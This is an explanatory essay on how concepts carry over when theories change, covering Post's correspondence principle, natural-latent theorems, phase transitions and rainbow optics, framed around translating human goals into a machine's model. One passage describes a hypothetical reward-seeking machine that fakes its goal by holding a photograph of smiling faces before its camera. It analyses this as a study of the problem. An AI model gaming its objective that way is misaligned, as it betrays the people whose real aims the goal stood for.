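In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post argued that an acceptable new theory has to turn into its predecessor under the conditions in which the predecessor had passed its tests. He called this the General Correspondence Principle, after the rule that helped Niels Bohr and others to build quantum mechanics in the 1920s. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, writes it as an equation:

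S* = T(L|Q)

Here S* is the well-tested part of the old theory and L is the new theory. Q is a condition that restricts L to the cases S* covers, and T translates what remains into the old theory's vocabulary. If S* is Newton's mechanics and L is special relativity, Q limits L to bodies moving much slower than light. Post's favourite example was the periodic table. Chemists kept its order of the elements when quantum physics changed their idea of an atom.

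Post thought theories that break the rule belong in the "wastepaper basket". In three centuries of physics and chemistry he found only one theory that broke it, quantum mechanics, and concluded that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. Hartmann believes that most physicists see no conflict, because they expect quantum mechanics to account for classical phenomena in principle.

Hartmann doubts that the principle applies as widely as Post claimed. One of his objections, which comes from Hans Radder, is that some equations of a new theory don't reduce to any equation of the old one. For example, the formula E = mc² for a body at rest stays the same at low speeds, and Newton's mechanics has no matching equation. This does little harm to a goal stated in old concepts, which only need counterparts in the new theory. But the new equations can give the machine options that nobody considered, such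 as using the 90 trillion joules that E = mc² assigns to a gram of matter.

Losses in the other direction are more serious. Thomas Kuhn held that a new theory usually fails to explain some things that the old one explained. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, for example, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, which the first oxygen chemists could not. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, defends Post by restricting the principle to highly mathematical theories of motion and by asking which losses are significant. Ancient astronomers modelled the paths of the planets as circles moving on circles. Copernicus moved the centre from the earth to the sun, but the method survived, and mathematicians now call it Fourier analysis.

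Hartmann finds this defence a little too easy, because Saunders counts whatever disappeared as insignificant. The complaint is stronger for goals than for physics. If someone valued living at the centre of the universe, Fourier analysis does not preserve what they valued. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, argues that philosophers have misstated the principle, and that it actually requires keeping as much of a refuted theory as the data allow.

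### "It all adds up to normality"

In discussions of AI, the same idea usually appears as a slogan from the novelist Greg Egan, "it all adds up to normality". Apples kept falling when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. A new theory can still greatly change our decisions and values, though some people take the slogan to mean that it won't. Relativity changed how engineers design navigation satellites, and the agent that came to believe in a giant outside computer still correctly predicted what its webcam would show.

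In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to turn the slogan into a theorem. One attempt concerns models built from a few known averages and as few other assumptions as possible. Such a model uses the highest-entropy (most spread-out) distribution that fits those averages.

Two models predict the states of three lamps, A, B and C, each evening. The old model has learned that A and B match on 90 per cent of evenings. The new model has not learned this, but it has learned that A and C match on 99 per cent. We can score each model by the average number of bits it needs to record an evening, where fewer is better.

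| Model | What it knows | Bits per evening |
|---|---|---|
| Old | A and B match on 90% of evenings | 2.47 |
| New | A and C match on 99% of evenings | 2.08 |
| Combined | both facts | 1.55 |

The new model beats the old one, but adding the old fact improves it further. To see why this always holds, write f for the quantities whose averages a model knows and μ for those averages. The maximum-entropy distribution is

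P(x) = e^(λ·(f(x) − μ))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and the weights λ are those that make Z as small as possible. The model's average score is the logarithm of Z. The new model is the combined model with the weights on the old facts held at zero, so freeing those weights can only lower Z or leave it unchanged. If Z falls, the new model was missing something. If it doesn't, the new model already reproduced the old averages.

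This is a correspondence theorem, but a limited one. It assumes that both models have the averages exactly right, and Wentworth himself pointed out that we can't learn anything about a model's internal structure from it. Kemeny and Oppenheim's standard for reduction had this second weakness too.

### Torn tickets

Wentworth's other theorem of 2020 does concern what is inside a model. Suppose a cloakroom attendant tears each ticket in two. Both halves are red or both are blue, and each half also carries its own random digit, 1 or 2. These are the probabilities of each combination:

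| Left half | Right: red 1 | Right: red 2 | Right: blue 1 | Right: blue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| red 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| blue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| blue 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

A good model has to account for the connection between the halves. It needs some variable U such that, once you know U, learning one half gives you no more information about the other. Many variables meet this condition, including the colour, the colour plus the phase of the moon, and a full description of the printing press. Wentworth wanted a smallest one, which anyone could calculate from any U that meets it.

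Such a variable exists only if the table of probabilities falls into separate blocks, as this one does, with the two halves varying independently inside each block. This is because each half is itself a possible U, since once you have seen one half, the other adds no information about it. So you must be able to calculate the smallest variable from either half alone, and the two calculations must always agree. That agreement is a deterministic constraint, which here is the rule that the colours match.

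Conversely, any U that explains the connection between the halves must determine the colour. Suppose that for some value of U, each half could be either red or blue. The halves are independent given U, so the left half would sometimes be red while the right half was blue, which never happens.

Very few things in the world are as tidy as these tickets, so a useful theorem has to tolerate some error. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the problem to work in information theory from the 1970s and gives an example with a single bit. If two people hold perfect copies of a fair coin toss, they share one bit. If one copy is replaced with a fresh toss in 1 per cent of cases, the copies still carry 0.955 bits of information about each other. But every combination is now possible, so the blocks merge, and the largest variable that both people can calculate with certainty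 contains 0 bits.

### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about two agents, here a person and a machine, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may disagree about anything else. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the person can be sure that their latent is a function of the machine's, whatever latent the machine uses.

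The answer uses two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ and X₂ tell you nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Either of two small, well-separated regions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, because even a cubic micrometre of air contains some 25 million molecules, and their energies fix the temperature to within about a twentieth of a degree. Once you know the temperature, the details of one region don't help you predict the details of the other. The air in the thermostat's divided room fails the test because neither half is enough to determine the average temperature.

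The main theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. As with the tickets, if X₁ and X₂ each reveal the person's concept, they share that information. The machine's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must include the concept.

That makes the conditions sufficient for translation. They are also necessary, given that the person's latent mediates. The machine might use X₁ itself as its latent, or X₂ itself, because both are mediators, if lazy ones. A concept that is certain to be translatable has to survive both of these choices, so it must be possible to read it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and that is redundancy. (Without the assumption that the person's latent mediates, a "concept" that always has the same value would pass, since anyone can calculate a constant.)

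Carrying a human concept into a machine's model requires only that the human concept be redundant and that the machine's latent mediate. The human concept doesn't have to explain everything the observations have in common, which helps with rough everyday concepts, since they seldom do.

Under the theorem, even a lazy machine that merely stored the raw feed from one camera would count as containing every concept one can read from that feed. The theorem doesn't show where to look for a concept or how long the calculation would take. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents. They expect systems with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still connects the observations. Experiments are needed to show whether trained neural networks do so.

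### Two thousand coin flips

The theorem measures errors in bits of entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains on average. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose that X₁ leaves e₁ bits of uncertainty about the person's concept, that X₂ leaves e₂ bits, and that X₁ and X₂ still share m bits once the machine's latent is known. Then

uncertainty about the concept, given the machine's latent ≤ m + e₁ + e₂

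X₁ would remove all but e₁ bits of the uncertainty about the concept that remains given the machine's latent. Nearly all the information X₁ would add about the concept is also in X₂, so it is information that the observations share and the latent lacks, which amounts to at most m + e₂ bits.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a biased coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the face that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a perfect mediator, so m = 0. The majority face in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority face.

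A short computer program gives a remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, which can be checked roughly by hand. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of 0.06 and leaves about one bit of uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell allow 0.058 bits for each batch, so the bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This bound is loose because the majority is calculated from the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly. They leave it to the reader to tighten the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

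Neither the majority nor the bias is a good natural latent, though. The majority accounts for only about one of the nearly 4 bits of information that the two batches share. The bias accounts for all of them, but one batch isn't enough to determine it exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures this shortfall. A second batch of equal size halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which adds half a bit of information however many flips she already has.

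| Candidate | Uncertainty left by one batch | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| the majority face | 0.058 bits | about 2.9 bits |
| the exact bias | the other batch adds 0.5 bits | none |

The same article finds the best compromise for two noisy measurements that follow the normal distribution. When the measurements are nearly identical, no latent can bring both kinds of error below about 0.2 bits. *Introduction*, an earlier piece in the same series, says it is unclear how much this reveals about other distributions.

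These errors are small in practice. For a nearly fair coin, the missing half bit means knowing the bias to within 1.6 percentage points instead of 1.1. Two people with separate batches could easily talk about "the bias of the coin", even though their concept fails the strict test.

### When the predictions differ

The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the chosen observations, but the problem arises with machines that predict better than people do. The assumption is safe for a ball dropped from a window, where Newton and Einstein agree to many decimal places, but false for a particle moving at nine tenths of light speed. We therefore again need Post's restriction to S*, the part of the old theory that had passed its tests. Hartmann notes that at any given time we can only guess how far that part extends.

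Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) had already shown that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal concepts, at least if the difference between predictions is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as de Blanc did for the corridor. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the channel works, and the other is almost certain that it is broken and produces noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly one in a million billion.

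Their predictions diverge by about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million, yet their natural latents have nothing in common. The agent who trusts the channel believes the input and output share the whole message, so its natural latent is the whole message. The sceptic believes they share nothing, so its natural latent is empty.

One fair objection is that these agents disagree enormously in any ordinary sense, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. If the channel stays as it is, a single message that arrives intact will convince the sceptic. One commenter thought a sudden change of concepts was the right response to decisive evidence, and compared it to a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. The example is still a warning about events that neither agent has yet observed, where different prior opinions can lead to completely different concepts.

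Wentworth and Lorell suggest several repairs, and the most useful one for human goals is to work with a single distribution. Suppose the human concept consists of two definite rules, one for classifying X₁ and one for classifying X₂, such as two ways of taking a temperature. The machine can use its own better predictions to check whether the two rules nearly always agree. If they do, any mediator in the machine's model determines the concept, even though the people who wrote the rules predicted the world less well.

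This requires concepts that are deterministic functions of the observations, but many latents are partly random. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that one can always replace a partly random natural latent with a deterministic one with only a modest increase in error, but others found a fatal flaw in it. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, has now proved the result with the help of language models, in a form that a computer can check. For two observations, the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, and it can't be lower than about 1.95. Even at 96, a partly random latent with a total error of 0.01 bits could become a deterministic one with an error of 0.96 bits, so for now the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

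### Concepts that nobody can read twice

Much of what people value seems to fail the redundancy condition. Most collectors care whether a painting is the original or a copy, but if the copy is too good for any laboratory to tell apart, nothing in any part of either canvas shows which is which. The present moment in Andromeda also seems to fail, since the four ways of restating "now" agree about every observation anyone could make. Pain may fail too, because someone who hides it well may leave no trace of it in their face or voice.

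In such cases the theorem does not establish whether the machine has the concept. A machine that modelled the painting's history could keep track of the original, and would have to if the history affected anything it was predicting. But nobody can deduce that a machine does this from the quality of its predictions about the canvas.

The choice of observations also matters. Temperature is redundant across regions of air that contain millions of molecules, but you can learn almost nothing about it from a single molecule. The two observations can also be of the same place at different times. In that case a natural latent is whatever persists while everything else gets scrambled, such as the amount of carbon in a sealed jar. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents can agree on how to divide the world into observations. This seems reasonable for cameras and thermometers, but it is less clear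 for an agent whose new physics has no separate places or times at the bottom level.

### A one-in-a-million difference

Even a concept that passes every test may not be safe to use as a goal, because the errors in the theorem are averages. If two yes-or-no concepts disagree only on an event with a probability of one in a million, knowing one leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other. That is about 25,000 times smaller than the half bit that Carol could ignore.

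The agent from the earlier example earns reward when its camera shows smiling faces. Suppose the human concept is "people in the room are smiling" and the machine's is "the camera shows people smiling". In ordinary footage, the two might disagree in one frame in a million, when someone happens to hold a photograph of smiling people in front of the lens. Either concept therefore works for describing that footage. But once the machine holds up such a photograph itself, they disagree in every frame.

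This can happen even if the machine has no hostility toward people. Suppose it makes up plans at random, one in a million of them involves a photograph, and using a photograph is the easiest way to get a high score. Then the chance that the machine finds this trick depends only on how many plans it considers.

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one uses a photograph |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
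| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A machine that reasons about its plans instead of drawing them at random would get there much faster. Economists call a related effect Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

Only some rare disagreements are dangerous. If the machine's concept excludes cases that the human concept includes, the machine misses some good outcomes but has no reason to seek out bad ones. It has reason to pursue a case that its concept wrongly includes only when that case scores higher than a genuine one or, as with faked smiles, is easier to produce.

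The theorem can't rule this out, because its averages describe a world in which the machine isn't yet pursuing the goal. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also cautions that low entropy may not imply that one variable determines another in any other sense. In the discussion of the million-bit channel, a commenter proposed comparing models by what they predict when someone intervenes, so that similar concepts would lead to similar actions. This comparison is closer to what a goal requires, but nobody in the discussion worked it out.

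One can also limit how hard the machine searches. If it picked at random from the best 1 per cent of the plans it might ordinarily make, no event could become more than 100 times as likely as under its ordinary planning, and the photograph would turn up at most once in ten thousand plans. But the machine would also pass over nearly all of the best honest plans.

Redundancy offers some protection. If people can tell whether a room is happy from the picture, the sound and what the guests do the next day, putting a photograph in front of the lens changes only the picture. A machine that compared all three would detect that its ways of applying the concept no longer agreed. The theorem doesn't determine which of them has kept the old meaning, but the disagreement is a good reason for the machine to stop and ask.

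## Boiling and freezing, and the limit of infinitely many particles

Temperature is a matter of degree, so a small error in translating it usually does little harm. But many concepts that people care about allow only two answers. Water has boiled or it hasn't, and a patient is alive or dead. Of these cases, physicists best understand phase transitions, such as boiling, freezing or a hot magnet losing its magnetism. They can derive almost everything about these changes from the behaviour of molecules, except the sharp line between phases, and philosophers still disagree about what follows from that.

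### Why no kettle can boil

In thermodynamics, which ignores molecules, the density of water at normal pressure is a discontinuous function of temperature, falling by a factor of about 1,600 at 100 °C. A phase transition is by definition a discontinuity of this kind, either in a quantity such as density or in the rate at which such a quantity changes.

Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat from molecules, yields no discontinuity for any real kettle. The calculation starts from the partition function

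Z = Σ e^(−E(s)/kT)

which adds up one term for every state s that the molecules can be in, where E(s) is the energy of that state. The free energy is F = −kT·ln Z, and quantities such as density follow from how F changes with pressure or temperature. Each term varies smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is also smooth, and so is its logarithm. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, admit that this isn't a rigorous theorem about every system, but they accept it, as most physicists do.

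Physicists get a jump by taking the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of molecules N and the volume both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. The need for this was once so unclear that Hendrik Kramers put it to a vote at a meeting in 1937. Leo Kadanoff later summed up the answer as "more is the same; infinitely more is different". But a litre of water has a finite number of molecules, about 3 × 10²⁵, so the water in a kettle never boils if we take the definition literally.

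A machine that took the infinite-particle definition of boiling literally would repeat the diamond agent's mistake. Once it learned that water consists of finitely many molecules, it would score every plan for making tea as "not boiled".

### Batterman's case for real discontinuities

Batterman (*Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, 2004) thinks the literal definition is right and the attempted reduction fails. The thermodynamic limit is singular at a phase transition, since every finite system behaves smoothly and only the infinite one jumps. He concludes that nobody can derive the jump from the theory of finite systems, and that Schaffner's remedy of deriving a corrected version fails too.

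Batterman's main opponent was Craig Callender, who had argued in 2001 that physicists who insist on the infinite limit take thermodynamics too seriously. Callender held that a real transition only has to approximate a discontinuity. Batterman replied that "smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear". He argued that liquid and vapour differ in kind, and that only a mathematical discontinuity represents that difference faithfully.

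He supports this with the example of a dripping tap. When a drop breaks off, the number of bodies of water jumps from one to two. The equations of fluid flow, which treat water as continuous, have a singularity at the moment of the break. Just before the break, the neck of water usually has the same shape whether the drop hangs from a tap or comes off a wave, although when water drips through a very thick oil, the shape does depend on how the drop formed. Molecules must matter once the neck is only a few molecules thick, yet physicists can continue the solution past the break without including molecular size in the equations. In a later paper, *Emergence, Singularities, and Symmetry Breaking*, Batterman (2009) argued that singularities are crucial to understanding at least some emergent features of the world.

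The tap shows that a description without molecules can be excellent at its own scale, but the water still has intermediate states, such as a thread three molecules wide. Batterman has since softened his position. Butterfield quotes him as admitting in 2010 that he had written "rather sloppily" of genuine physical singularities, and that it was better to think of a qualitative change at a given scale.

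### Butterfield's steep functions

Butterfield traces the puzzle to asking only one question about the finite system. His example is a series of functions, one for each whole number N:

g_N(x) = −1 if x is below −1/N, N·x if x is between −1/N and 1/N, and +1 if x is above 1/N.

Is the function discontinuous? The answer is no for every finite N and yes in the limit, where it steps straight from −1 to 1. Someone who recorded only this answer would see nothing change as N grew, and then a sudden reversal at infinity. The values of the function change much more gradually:

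| x | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 10²³ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At N = 10²³ the function differs from its limit only when x is within 10⁻²³ of zero. Butterfield applies this to a magnet below the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. In this case, x is the strength of an outside magnetic field and g is the magnetisation, which reverses direction as the field passes through zero. The reversal is steeper in magnets with more atoms.

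A rough estimate for boiling gives the same picture. Suppose N water molecules at normal pressure are either all liquid or all vapour. The odds of vapour are then

e^(N·L·(T − T_b)/(k·T_b²)) to 1

where L is the heat needed to vaporise one molecule and T_b is the boiling point. The odds go from 1 to 9 against vapour to 9 to 1 in favour as the temperature rises by about 125/N degrees.

| Water molecules | Width of the transition |
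|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 °C |
| 1 million | 0.0001 °C |
| 10²³ (about 3 grams) | 10⁻²¹ °C |

The finite number of molecules in a kettle of water blurs the boiling transition too little for any thermometer to detect. The water at the bottom boils well before the water at the top, which blurs the transition far more.

The same estimate shows how close a finite system comes to having a singularity. Write z for e^(L·(T − T_b)/(k·T_b²)), so that z = 1 at the boiling point. Apart from a smooth factor, the partition function is 1 + z^N, and a jump can occur only where this is zero. At real temperatures z is positive, so 1 + z^N is never zero. For complex z, it has N zeros, spaced evenly around the unit circle, and the nearest are about π/N from z = 1. As N grows, these nearest zeros approach the boiling point, and they reach it in the limit. C. N. Yang and T. D. Lee built a theory of phase transitions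 on this idea in 1952. It gives "approximately singular" a definite meaning, which Batterman had thought impossible.

Batterman's case is stronger on what counts as close. However large N is, some x just above zero has g_N(x) near 0, while the limit there is 1. The functions approach the step point by point, but they don't approach it under a standard like the one Fletcher prefers for spacetimes, which requires a match across every bounded region at once. In practice this matters only if something can hold a system inside the narrow range where g_N and its limit differ, and nobody can hold a kettle within 10⁻²¹ degrees of its boiling point.

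Under Paul Mainwood's proposed definition, a finite system, such as the water in a kettle, undergoes a phase transition if its free energy has a singularity in the limit of infinitely many particles. One can add that the system must have enough particles. How many are enough is left vague, but Butterfield and Bouatta accept this because "boil" is itself a vague word.

### Emergence without a failure of reduction

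Butterfield uses phase transitions to illustrate how emergence is compatible with reduction. We can deduce the perfectly sharp jump by taking the limit of infinitely many particles, and finite systems already have a weaker version of it, a steep curve.

He also denies that emergence needs a singular limit, using Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel as his example. Suppose a croupier's habits bias where the wheel stops, with the chance rising steadily from zero once round the wheel. If one half is red and the other black, red may come up only 25 per cent of the time. With 18 red and 18 black pockets in alternation, the same bias gives red 48.6 per cent. As the number of pockets grows, the figure approaches 50 per cent. These even odds are a new and stable feature that doesn't depend on the croupier, yet the limit is regular.

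*Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* attributes part of the disagreement to mixing up two comparisons. Phase transitions are emergent when we compare many molecules with a few. The reduction holds between two descriptions of the same large collection, one in terms of heat and the other in terms of molecules.

De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, distinguishes reduction from emergence differently. For him, reduction relates the mathematics of two theories, while emergence concerns what their terms refer to in the world. He uses the magnetisation of a magnet as a case study. His distinction is useful for ontology identification because a machine could derive the whole steep curve from molecular physics without anything in the derivation marking the steep part as what people call boiling.

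### An infinite kettle is not needed

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, argues that physicists who use the thermodynamic limit are usually describing a real kettle inexactly, even though they seem to be describing an imaginary one with infinitely many molecules. He calls an inexact description of the real system an approximation. An idealisation is a different system, real or imagined, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. For a stone falling through air, "the stone's speed is g·t" is an approximation, and a stone falling in a vacuum, which obeys the formula exactly, is an idealisation.

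The distinction matters because the limit of a property need not be a property of the limit. Norton illustrates this with solids that start as a ball of radius 1:

| How the ball grows | Surface area divided by volume approaches | Shape in the limit | Ratio for that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| into a long capsule with rounded ends | 2 | endless cylinder | 2 |
| into a long ellipsoid | 2.36 | endless cylinder | 2 |
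| equally in all directions | 0 | none | none |

The endless cylinder approximates a long capsule well but a long ellipsoid poorly. An infinitely large ball doesn't exist, because no point on its surface could be at a finite distance from its centre.

Infinite systems in physics can have much more serious problems. An infinite row of weights joined by springs can start moving with no cause, which violates the conservation of energy. Norton points out that physicists add conditions to rule out such motions because finite rows never move this way. Physicists therefore use finite systems to decide what infinite ones may do. He thinks the theory of phase transitions needs only limiting properties, and that evidence of a true discontinuity in a real substance would refute the atomic theory of matter.

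Bangu (2019), in *Discontinuities and singularities, data and phenomena*, defends the other side by distinguishing data, such as the readings in a laboratory notebook, from phenomena, the stable facts that scientists infer from them. The melting point of lead is a phenomenon, and it may not equal any single reading. Similarly, a discontinuity might represent the phenomenon of boiling even though no set of readings contains one. This makes good sense of how physicists use thermodynamics. But an extremely steep curve fits the readings equally well and, unlike a discontinuity, is compatible with a finite number of atoms.

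### Why magnets and fluids share a number

Batterman's argument from critical points is harder to answer. At 374 °C and about 218 times normal pressure, liquid water and steam become indistinguishable. Just below that temperature, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to

|t|^β, where t = (T − T_c)/T_c

and T_c is the critical temperature. The magnetisation of a heated magnet disappears by the same law. For fluids, and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one line, β is about 0.325. Halving the distance to the critical temperature therefore cuts the density difference or the magnetisation by about 20 per cent. Physicists call this universality, and β is one of several critical exponents that such different materials share.

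An older method called mean-field theory, in which each atom responds only to the average of all the others, gives β = 1/2, which doesn't match the measured value. Averaging leaves out the fluctuations that matter most near the critical point. Computer simulations that include these fluctuations find an exponent close to the measured one, using only finite grids of atoms. Batterman takes mean-field theory's failure as a sign that the singular limit has defeated reduction, but the failure looks more like a result of the averaging.

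The explanation of universality comes from the renormalisation group, a method of repeated coarse-graining. Take a flat grid of spins, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to agree. Let K be the strength of that tendency divided by kT, so that a large K means a cold magnet. Then:

1. Replace each block of two by two spins with a single spin, for example by majority vote.
2. Shrink the picture until the blocks are as close together as the original spins were.
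3. Work out the value of K for the new grid, and repeat.

A rough recipe by Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff gives the new value as K′ = ½·ln cosh(4K). Here are two magnets that start with nearly the same K:

| Steps | Slightly warmer magnet | Slightly colder magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.745 |

On a coarse enough view, the warmer magnet is completely disordered and the colder one completely ordered. A fixed point lies between them at a K of about 0.305, where K stays the same at every step. (The recipe is crude, since the exact critical value for this grid is 0.441. The closeness of 0.305 to β is a coincidence.) Near the fixed point, K's distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.68 per step, and physicists calculate the exponents from such factors.

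Most other differences between materials, such as the exact forces between their atoms, shrink instead. A difference that halves at each step falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Magnets and fluids that start out different therefore approach the same fixed point and share its exponents.

Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation works for finite systems. The distance over which spins tend to match, called the correlation length, halves at every step. At a fixed point, halving must leave it unchanged, so it is either zero or infinite, and at the critical point it is infinite. No finite magnet has an infinite correlation length, so Batterman and Margaret Morrison conclude that the explanation depends on the infinite limit.

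Norton replies that the steps require finite grids. Each step divides the number of spins by four, which is meaningless if the number is infinite, and the partition function of an infinite grid is zero or infinite. The exponents come from large but finite grids near the fixed point, and the fixed point only completes the diagram. Wu's *Explaining Universality* (2021) also argues that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems, although the method refers to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several others on this side, along with a 2023 paper by Vincent Ardourel and Sorin Bangu that looks for a more nuanced position.

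The table suggests that Norton and Wu are right. A grid of 256 by 256 spins shrinks to a single block in eight steps. By then the two magnets have clearly diverged, so the finite grid is large enough to tell them apart. A magnet that started within 0.0001 of the fixed point would still be only about 0.006 away from it after those eight steps, too close to show which side it was on. Butterfield and Bouatta describe the same effect in real materials. A sample behaves as if it were infinite until the correlation length approaches the sample's size, and then peaks that looked infinite turn out to be tall but finite.

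Universality is the most encouraging kind of multiple realisability for anyone looking for human concepts in a machine's model, because we know why the details don't matter. Two models with different forces between atoms can still give the same critical exponents. But nobody has shown that "alive" or "happy" corresponds to a fixed point of any transformation.

### Alive or dead

Suppose a hospital's machine has the goal of keeping patients alive, and its new model describes a body cell by cell. Nothing in the model switches from "alive" to "dead". When the heart stops, brain cells begin to die within minutes, while skin cells can survive for many hours. The model does contain a graded quantity, such as the share s of the brain's functions that still work or could recover. The graded version of the concept therefore has an exact counterpart in the model, but the yes-or-no version has none,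 just as the jump has none in a finite kettle.

Physicists can ignore this difference for a kettle because the threshold hardly matters. If we count water as boiled at a 90 per cent chance of vapour instead of a 10 per cent chance, the boiling point changes by no more than 10⁻²¹ degrees. For a dying patient, moving the threshold on s from 10 to 90 per cent could shift the time of death by minutes or hours.

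The huge number of cells doesn't by itself make the change sharp. A thousand spins that don't interact respond to a magnetic field as gradually as a single spin does. The response becomes steep only when interactions align the spins with one another. Cells do depend on one another, above all through the blood supply, but they don't all fail at the same moment.

Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, and different countries have chosen different ones. In Britain, doctors confirm death after at least five minutes without heartbeat or breathing. Italian law requires twenty minutes without electrical activity in the heart. An Italian doctor and a British one can therefore agree about the state of every cell in a body and still record different times of death.

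The threshold also affects where a machine directs its effort. If a patient counts as alive whenever s is above 0.5, the machine has a strong reason to raise someone from 0.49 to 0.51 and none to help them recover further. If it instead adds up s over all patients, it will value two people at 0.5 the same as one in perfect health and one dead. Few people would accept either rule, and better biology wouldn't fix either one.

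The designers could follow Mainwood and leave the borderline vague, with instructions to ask a doctor about any patient in between. That seems the best of these options, but it works less well than it does for kettles, because kettles are almost never borderline, while many of an intensive care unit's hardest decisions are about patients who are.

Medicine also produces cases that the old concept never covered. Surgeons repairing the main artery from the heart sometimes cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation for half an hour. The patient has no heartbeat and almost no brain activity, and most recover. They would be dead if death meant five minutes without circulation. Doctors regard them as alive because a surgical team is about to restart the heart, so "dead" depends partly on what other people can do, much as entropy depended on whether one had Alice's membranes. A machine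 with better medicine could restart hearts much later than doctors can now. It would then need to know whether a person any doctor today would pronounce dead is still a patient it has to keep alive.

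## Rainbows, quantum particles and limits that need new concepts

The finite number of molecules in a kettle blurs the boiling point far too little for anyone to notice. Light has a singular limit too, but its discrepancy is visible to the naked eye. Some rainbows have faint extra arcs just inside the main bow, which the older theory, ray optics, does not predict. Ray optics treats light as travelling along lines. Physicists recover it from wave optics by letting the wavelength shrink to zero relative to the other lengths involved, such as the radius of a raindrop.

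### Too much light at 42 degrees

A rainbow is sunlight that has entered raindrops, reflected once off the back and come out again. Jagla and Rojo (2025), in *Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes*, give the angle θ between the returning ray and the direction of the sun:

θ = 4·arcsin(z/n) − 2·arcsin(z)

Here z is how far from the drop's centre line the ray enters, as a fraction of the radius, and n is the refractive index of water, about 4/3.

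| z | θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.5 | 28.1° |
| 0.8 | 41.2° |
| 0.86 | 42.0° |
| 0.9 | 41.5° |
| 1 | 14.4° |

The angle rises to 42° and then falls again. No ray returns at a larger angle, and many return just below 42°. For instance, all the rays that enter between 0.8 and 0.9 come out within one degree of each other. Physicists call an edge where rays bunch up like this a caustic. The bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool are also caustics.

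In ray optics, the brightness just inside the rainbow's edge is proportional to 1/√α, where α is the angle from the edge. For light of one colour from a single point, the brightness at the edge is therefore infinite. The total light is still finite, because the integral of 1/√α up to the edge is finite.

### Fringes beside the caustic

At each angle just below 42°, two rays come out, one from either side of z = 0.86. Early in the nineteenth century, Thomas Young pointed out that they travel different distances, so their waves reinforce each other at some angles and cancel at others. This explains the extra arcs, but Young's formula still gives infinite brightness at the edge.

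George Airy removed the infinity by adding up the waves from every point of the wavefront, instead of from two rays. In Airy's theory, the brightness is proportional to the square of what mathematicians now call the Airy function:

Ai(x) = (1/π)·∫₀^∞ cos(u³/3 + x·u) du

The variable x is −α/w, where w is a small angle that depends on the wavelength and the size of the drop. The function oscillates on the bright side of the edge and fades quickly to zero on the dark side, where x is positive and the waves nearly cancel.

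| Angle inside the edge, in units of w | Brightness in ray optics | Brightness in wave optics |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (dark side) | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | infinite | 44% |
| 1.0 | 55% | 100% |
| 2.3 | 36% | 0 |
| 3.2 | 31% | 61% |

All percentages are shares of the peak in wave optics. For orange light and a drop one millimetre across, w is about 0.32°, so the brightest light is about a third of a degree inside the edge. The sun's half-degree width blurs the pattern, so the extra arcs show up best when the drops are small and the fringes broad.

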